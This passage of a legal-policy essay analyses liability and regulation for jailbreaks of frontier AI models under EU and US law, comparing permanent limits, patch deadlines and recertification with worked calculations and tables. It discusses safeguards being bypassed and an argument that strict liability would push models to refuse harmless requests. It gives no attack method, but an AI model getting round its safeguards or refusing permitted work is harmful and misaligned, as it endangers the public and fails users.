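Courts face the same problem when an injured person sues a manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

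Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 went on the market earlier, so the 1985 directive still applies to them. A major update could change this, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive's recitals, in the text published by the Council of the EU, add that the relevant expectations are those of the public at large, and that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer therefore couldn't escape liability just by writing in its system card that universal jailbreaks probably exist, though a court would still have to decide how much resistance to jailbreaks the public is entitled to expect.

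Two other provisions matter for jailbreaks. Supplying an update doesn't in itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so a developer can release a patch without conceding a lawsuit. An attacker's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the developer's liability. The recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a vulnerability.

The choice among the four rules would affect these lawsuits too. If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Every later-discovered jailbreak above the limit could trigger this presumption under a permanent limit, while only a late or failed fix could trigger it under a duty to fix.

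#### When a flaw was impossible to discover

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the manufacturer can't rely on its own ignorance.

The period for judging whether a flaw was discoverable can extend beyond release to the whole time the product is under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if, among other things, it can supply updates, so the developer of a hosted model keeps control until it switches the model off. If a jailbreak becomes public in July, the developer can hardly argue in August that the flaw was undiscoverable, even though it might have had a good argument in March.

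The outcome is less clear if someone uses the jailbreak in May, before any specialist knows about it. The developer could argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw because the technique wasn't in the scientific literature. The victim could reply that red teams already knew how to search for jailbreaks and would have found this one with enough time. A court probably wouldn't call a flaw undiscoverable if testers could find similar ones within hours, as AISI did with GPT-5.6. The defence would be more convincing for a flaw as hard to find as EUCLEAK. No court has decided this, because the Directive has not begun to apply.

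A separate defence covers defects that arose after the product went on the market. A developer might argue that its model was safe enough in March and became defective only when attackers improved. The Directive rules out this defence if the defect is due to a lack of updates that were necessary to maintain safety and within the manufacturer's control. A developer that had a patch ready in July but held it back until October couldn't use this defence for an injury in September.

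This restriction on withheld updates does not apply to the development risk defence. In practice, this rarely helps developers, because they usually can't patch a flaw that nobody can discover.

The Directive doesn't itself oblige anyone to supply updates, and a manufacturer isn't responsible if the product's owner fails to install one. This would help a developer who publishes a corrected version of a downloadable model. The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

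#### Who can claim, and where the defence may disappear

Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive. They can claim for death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not for property they use exclusively for work. If criminals used a jailbroken model to shut down a hospital, an injured patient could sue the developer, but the hospital would have to rely on other laws to recover its losses.

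Member states may remove the development risk defence. A state whose law already does so can keep its rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new rule must limit it to specific categories of products and show that it is proportionate and in the public interest. A state could therefore make developers of the most capable AI models liable even for jailbreaks that nobody could have discovered. That would bring its liability law close to a permanent limit, though developers would pay only when someone was hurt.

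### Reasonable care in the United States

In the US, most such lawsuits would depend on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. According to Fathom, an AI governance advocacy group, courts consider the likelihood and severity of the harm and the burden of further precautions. Under one common version of the test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

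Suppose an undiscovered jailbreak carries an expected harm of $3 million. Another month of red-teaming before release would cost $2 million and have a 10% chance of finding it, which is worth only $300,000. Skipping that month isn't negligent on these numbers. After someone reports the jailbreak, a patch costs $500,000 and prevents nearly all of the harm, so failing to patch is negligent. The same test therefore excuses the developer before the discovery and condemns it afterwards, much like a duty to fix. (The extra month of testing might find other jailbreaks too, and a fair calculation would include them.)

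Lawsuits over data breaches work in a similar way. A company that holds sensitive data must take reasonable care to protect it, and Fathom lists ignoring known vulnerabilities among the failures that lead to negligence claims. This standard fits jailbreaks fairly well, except that a company whose database leaks has usually accepted the victims' data, while the victim of a jailbreak may be a stranger to the developer. The developer could therefore argue that it owed the victim no duty. Ramakrishnan notes that US courts have limited the duties of sellers whose customers misuse ordinary products. For example, courts have held that car dealers don't have to check whether buyers have valid driving licences.

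Legal and industry standards make the test less vague. Courts often treat the violation of a protective statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. They also give considerable weight to a failure to follow industry safety standards and best practices. But following common practice isn't always enough. In 1932, a US court found that tugboats without working radios were unseaworthy, even though most tugboats didn't carry radios.

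*Operational Agency* (2026) applies these ideas to AI, arguing that a developer's failure to search for and patch jailbreaks would be strong evidence of negligence. It also treats safeguards that users can easily bypass as an unreasonable design if stronger ones were feasible.

The developer might still blame the person who used the jailbreak, since a deliberate act by someone else can break the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that courts should accept this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, because otherwise a developer could profit from its own weak safeguards. This distinction is sensible, but anyone can copy a sophisticated jailbreak once it is public, so a court would have to ask how sophisticated it was on the day of the attack.

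US and EU law also give developers different reasons to keep records. In the EU, Freshfields advises manufacturers to document why they fixed a flaw immediately or delayed the fix, because a consistent record can support their defence. In the US, the same record can help a developer prove it took care, but it can also help a victim prove the developer knew about the danger. If the record shows that the developer consciously disregarded the risk, a court may award punitive damages.

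### Should careful developers pay anyway?

Some scholars and advocates think negligence is too lenient for frontier AI and favour strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI with blasting dynamite, which remains dangerous even when done carefully.

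The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the same comparison in *Your AI Breaks It?* and adds a neighbour's pet tiger. In other work that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that negligence law fails when current science can't predict or prevent a model's harmful behaviour, because a court can't name a precaution the developer should have taken. A jailbreak discovered after approval fits this description quite well.

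Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself negligent if the remaining risk was too large. This reply is somewhat persuasive for jailbreaks. OpenAI couldn't have known which technique would next defeat GPT-5.6, but AISI had told it to expect more of the same kind. A jury can judge a developer's decision to release a dangerous model with this knowledge.

He also thinks strict liability for misuse would make models less useful. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that one of its students becomes a successful hacker. If the developer had to pay for the student's crimes, it would have a reason to make the model refuse many harmless requests too, because it would pay for every misuse but wouldn't receive most of the benefit that honest users get. This argument is strongest for general skills such as programming and weaker for detailed help with a biological weapon, which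 very few honest users need.

#### The developer that can't pay

Ramakrishnan's other main argument concerns disasters so large that they would bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion can choose among three safety programmes to guard against a disaster that would cost $200 billion. The table shows each programme's cost plus the expected loss, first for a developer under strict liability and then for society.

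| Safety programme | Remaining risk | Expected total for the developer | Expected total for society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but the developer saves money by choosing the basic one because it can't lose more than the $5 billion it has.

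A negligence rule gives the developer another reason to be careful, since a court may excuse the developer from liability if it took enough care. If the court would accept the advanced programme, the developer pays $50 million instead of the $60 million total for the basic one. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the basic one is still cheaper for the developer. On these numbers, negligence improves on strict liability but doesn't get the developer to do what society needs.

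Ramakrishnan reaches a compatible conclusion. He wants regulation before harm occurs, with independent parties who can check that developers investigate and reduce risks, because he thinks liability of any kind discourages developers from investigating and disclosing them and can't provide enough incentive to prevent the largest disasters. For severe jailbreaks, this favours fixed duties and outside testing over waiting for victims to sue.

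#### Positions between strict liability and negligence

Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's work on civil liability for AI, argues that one influential US definition of a product malfunction penalises developers for adding safeguards. Under that definition, a product malfunctions when it departs from what its maker intended. A developer intends a safeguard to block all harmful content, so every failure would count as a malfunction, however carefully the developer designed the safeguard. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* summarises his argument.

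He proposes asking instead whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. This test doesn't demand perfection, but it fits jailbreaks awkwardly because the consumer may be the attacker, with a victim who never saw the warning.

Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make the answer depend on how much risk remains after reasonable precautions, and on who can reduce and insure that risk. Developers are in the best position to reduce the risk of jailbreaks. Insuring it is harder because one technique can work on many models. In 2025, for example, almost the same wording worked on eight AI services. An insurer that covered all the developers could face claims from all of them at once.

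*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would give developers more protection by shielding those that join an approved private oversight scheme from tort liability for their users' misuse. Under a milder option, courts would presume that a participating developer took reasonable care, and victims could try to prove otherwise. If a complete shield depended only on tests at approval, a developer could ignore new jailbreaks and keep its protection. The shield would be more defensible if developers lost it for missing a patch deadline.

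### One jailbreak under the four rules

Suppose a regulator approves a hosted model on day 0. A researcher reports a severe jailbreak on day 90, the developer installs a patch on day 104, and an outside tester confirms on day 120 that the patch works. The weakness already existed on day 0, but no specialist knew about it then.

| Rule | Is there a violation? | What the law requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
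| Permanent limit | Yes, from day 0 to day 104 | The developer should have prevented the jailbreak |
| Approval-day test | No | Nothing. The developer patches only if it wants to |
| Duty to fix within 14 days of the report | No, if the patch counts from its installation. If the deadline includes verification, the developer is 16 days late | The developer must block the jailbreak by day 104 |
| Power to order | No, unless the developer disobeys | The authority may restrict the model, for example from day 91 until day 104 or 120 |

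Under the permanent limit, the violation began 90 days before either the developer or the regulator knew about it. A daily fine for those 90 days would punish the developer mainly for how long outsiders took to find the jailbreak.

Under a duty to fix, it is probably best to count the patch from day 104 and let the later test decide whether it was good enough. If the tester finds on day 120 that the patch failed, the developer has been late since day 104. If the patch works but the tester needs 16 days to confirm it, the developer shouldn't be penalized for the delay. But the developer should be held responsible if the test took longer because it sent the wrong version.

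A developer that meets the deadline can still owe compensation. If an attacker uses the jailbreak to injure someone in the EU on day 60, the developer could try to prove that the flaw was undiscoverable. If the injury happens on day 95 instead, that defence would probably fail, because the researcher reported the flaw on day 90. The developer may then have to pay even though it is working on a patch and has nine days left before the deadline.

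A US court would focus on the developer's conduct in both cases. For day 60, it would ask whether reasonable testing would have found the jailbreak. For day 95, it might ask whether the developer should have switched off the affected feature while it built the patch. If the developer could have done so cheaply, the 14-day deadline might not protect it from a negligence claim.

A fine punishes the developer for what it did, while the Product Liability Directive determines who bears the victim's loss. Lawmakers could therefore reasonably excuse the developer from the fine and still make it compensate the victim.

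### What recertification alone would achieve

A law could rely on regular recertification instead of a patch deadline. Each renewal would include finding and fixing any jailbreaks that had appeared since the last one. Suppose severe jailbreaks appear at random, twice a year on average, and the developer fixes them only at renewal. The model is then exposed from the first new jailbreak in a cycle until the next renewal.

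If λ is the average number of severe jailbreaks per year, the chance that none has appeared after t years is e^(−λt). Adding up this chance over a cycle of R years gives the expected time before the first jailbreak, counting only time within the cycle, which is (1 − e^(−λR))/λ. Subtracting that from the length of the cycle gives the expected time with an open flaw:

R − (1 − e^(−λR))/λ

If new jailbreaks appear at random, averaging two a year, and approval is renewed annually, an average of 1 − 0.432 = 0.568 years, or about 207 days, of each approval period falls after the first new jailbreak. With renewal every four years, as for some certificates under the AI Act, the average is about 3.5 years out of four.

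If the developer instead fixes each jailbreak within 14 days, the model is exposed for at most about 27 days a year on average, allowing for times when two jailbreaks are open at once. To match that through renewals alone, the regulator would have to recertify the model about once a month.

The calculation assumes that jailbreaks appear independently at a steady rate, that every renewal catches all of them, and that every fix works. For the 14-day deadline, it also assumes that somebody reports each jailbreak as soon as attackers can use it. The next table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time.

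| Assumption | Days exposed per year with annual renewal | Days exposed per year with 14-day fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two severe jailbreaks a year | 207 | 27 |
| Twelve a year | 335 | 135 |
| One every five years | 34 | 3 |
| Two a year, but each renewal misses half of the open ones | 344 in the long run | 27 |
| Two a year, but attackers use each one for 60 days before anyone reports it | 207 | 122 |

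Annual renewal performs tolerably only when severe flaws are rare, as they may be in security chips.

In the last row, halving the deadline to seven days would reduce the exposure from 122 days to about 112, but halving the period before the report, from 60 days to 30, would reduce it to about 78. A regulator with a limited budget might therefore do more good by funding continuous testing and a reporting channel, which help find jailbreaks early, than by enforcing a shorter deadline.

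Real jailbreaks probably come in clusters, because one published idea leads to many variants. For the same average number of jailbreaks per year, clustering reduces the number of exposed days, since more jailbreaks are unpatched at the same time. Narrow patches increase the number of exposed days, because each leaves a variant for attackers to find. The number of exposed days also doesn't measure harm directly, since one day with a public jailbreak for biological weapons could be worse than a year with an obscure one for minor hacking tasks.

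### How the existing regimes compare

Most of the regimes described above rely mainly on a duty to fix or report flaws, often backed by a power to issue orders. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to a permanent limit because they require robustness throughout a system's life, though only at an "appropriate" level. Binding repair deadlines are usually measured in days only when an authority sets them for a particular flaw.

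| Case | Trigger | Deadline | Who decides | When a violation occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | Report of a bypass | Immediate licence requirement, no deadline for a patch | US Commerce Secretary | When the developer gives a foreign national access without a licence |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Jailbreaks found in testing before release | None in law | OpenAI | None for the jailbreaks themselves |
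| Cyber Resilience Act | Discovery of a flaw, or of attacks that use it | Fix "without delay", report attacks within 24 and 72 hours | Manufacturer, then national authority | On sale with a known exploitable flaw, or after a late fix or report |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Reason to think the system no longer complies | Immediate correction, or at most 15 working days after an authority's order | Developer, then national authority | When robustness is no longer appropriate, or the developer fails to correct it |
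| AI Act, ban on intimate and child abuse imagery | Observed or reported misuse | No fixed period, but the AI Office can set one for systems it oversees | Developer, then the AI Office or a national authority | When safeguards are inadequate or the developer doesn't correct misuse |
| AI Act and code, general-purpose models | Developer's safety justification fails | Reasonable time to update it, then five working days to send it | Developer, then European Commission | When the developer fails to assess or reduce the risk, or disobeys an order |
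| California, New York and Illinois | Critical safety incident, usually with actual harm | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two | Developer, then state authorities | After a late report, or when a large developer breaks its own framework |
| EU security chip certificates | Possible flaw, product change or approaching expiry | No fixed period for a repair | Manufacturer, then certification body | When the manufacturer neglects its duties. A flaw alone can still cost it the certificate |
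| US medical devices | Flaw with an unacceptable or uncontrolled risk | Regular patch cycle or "as soon as possible". Guidance recommends 60 days for uncontrolled risks | Manufacturer, with FDA review | When the manufacturer doesn't provide required patches or leaves an uncontrolled risk in place |
| Aircraft | Unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the same design | Set for each flaw, sometimes before the next flight | FAA or EASA | When an operator flies without meeting the directive |
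| EU Product Liability Directive | Damage caused by a defective product | None for a repair | National court | No violation is necessary for compensation |
| US negligence law | Injury caused by a lack of care | Whatever is reasonable | Judge and jury | When the developer fails to take reasonable care |
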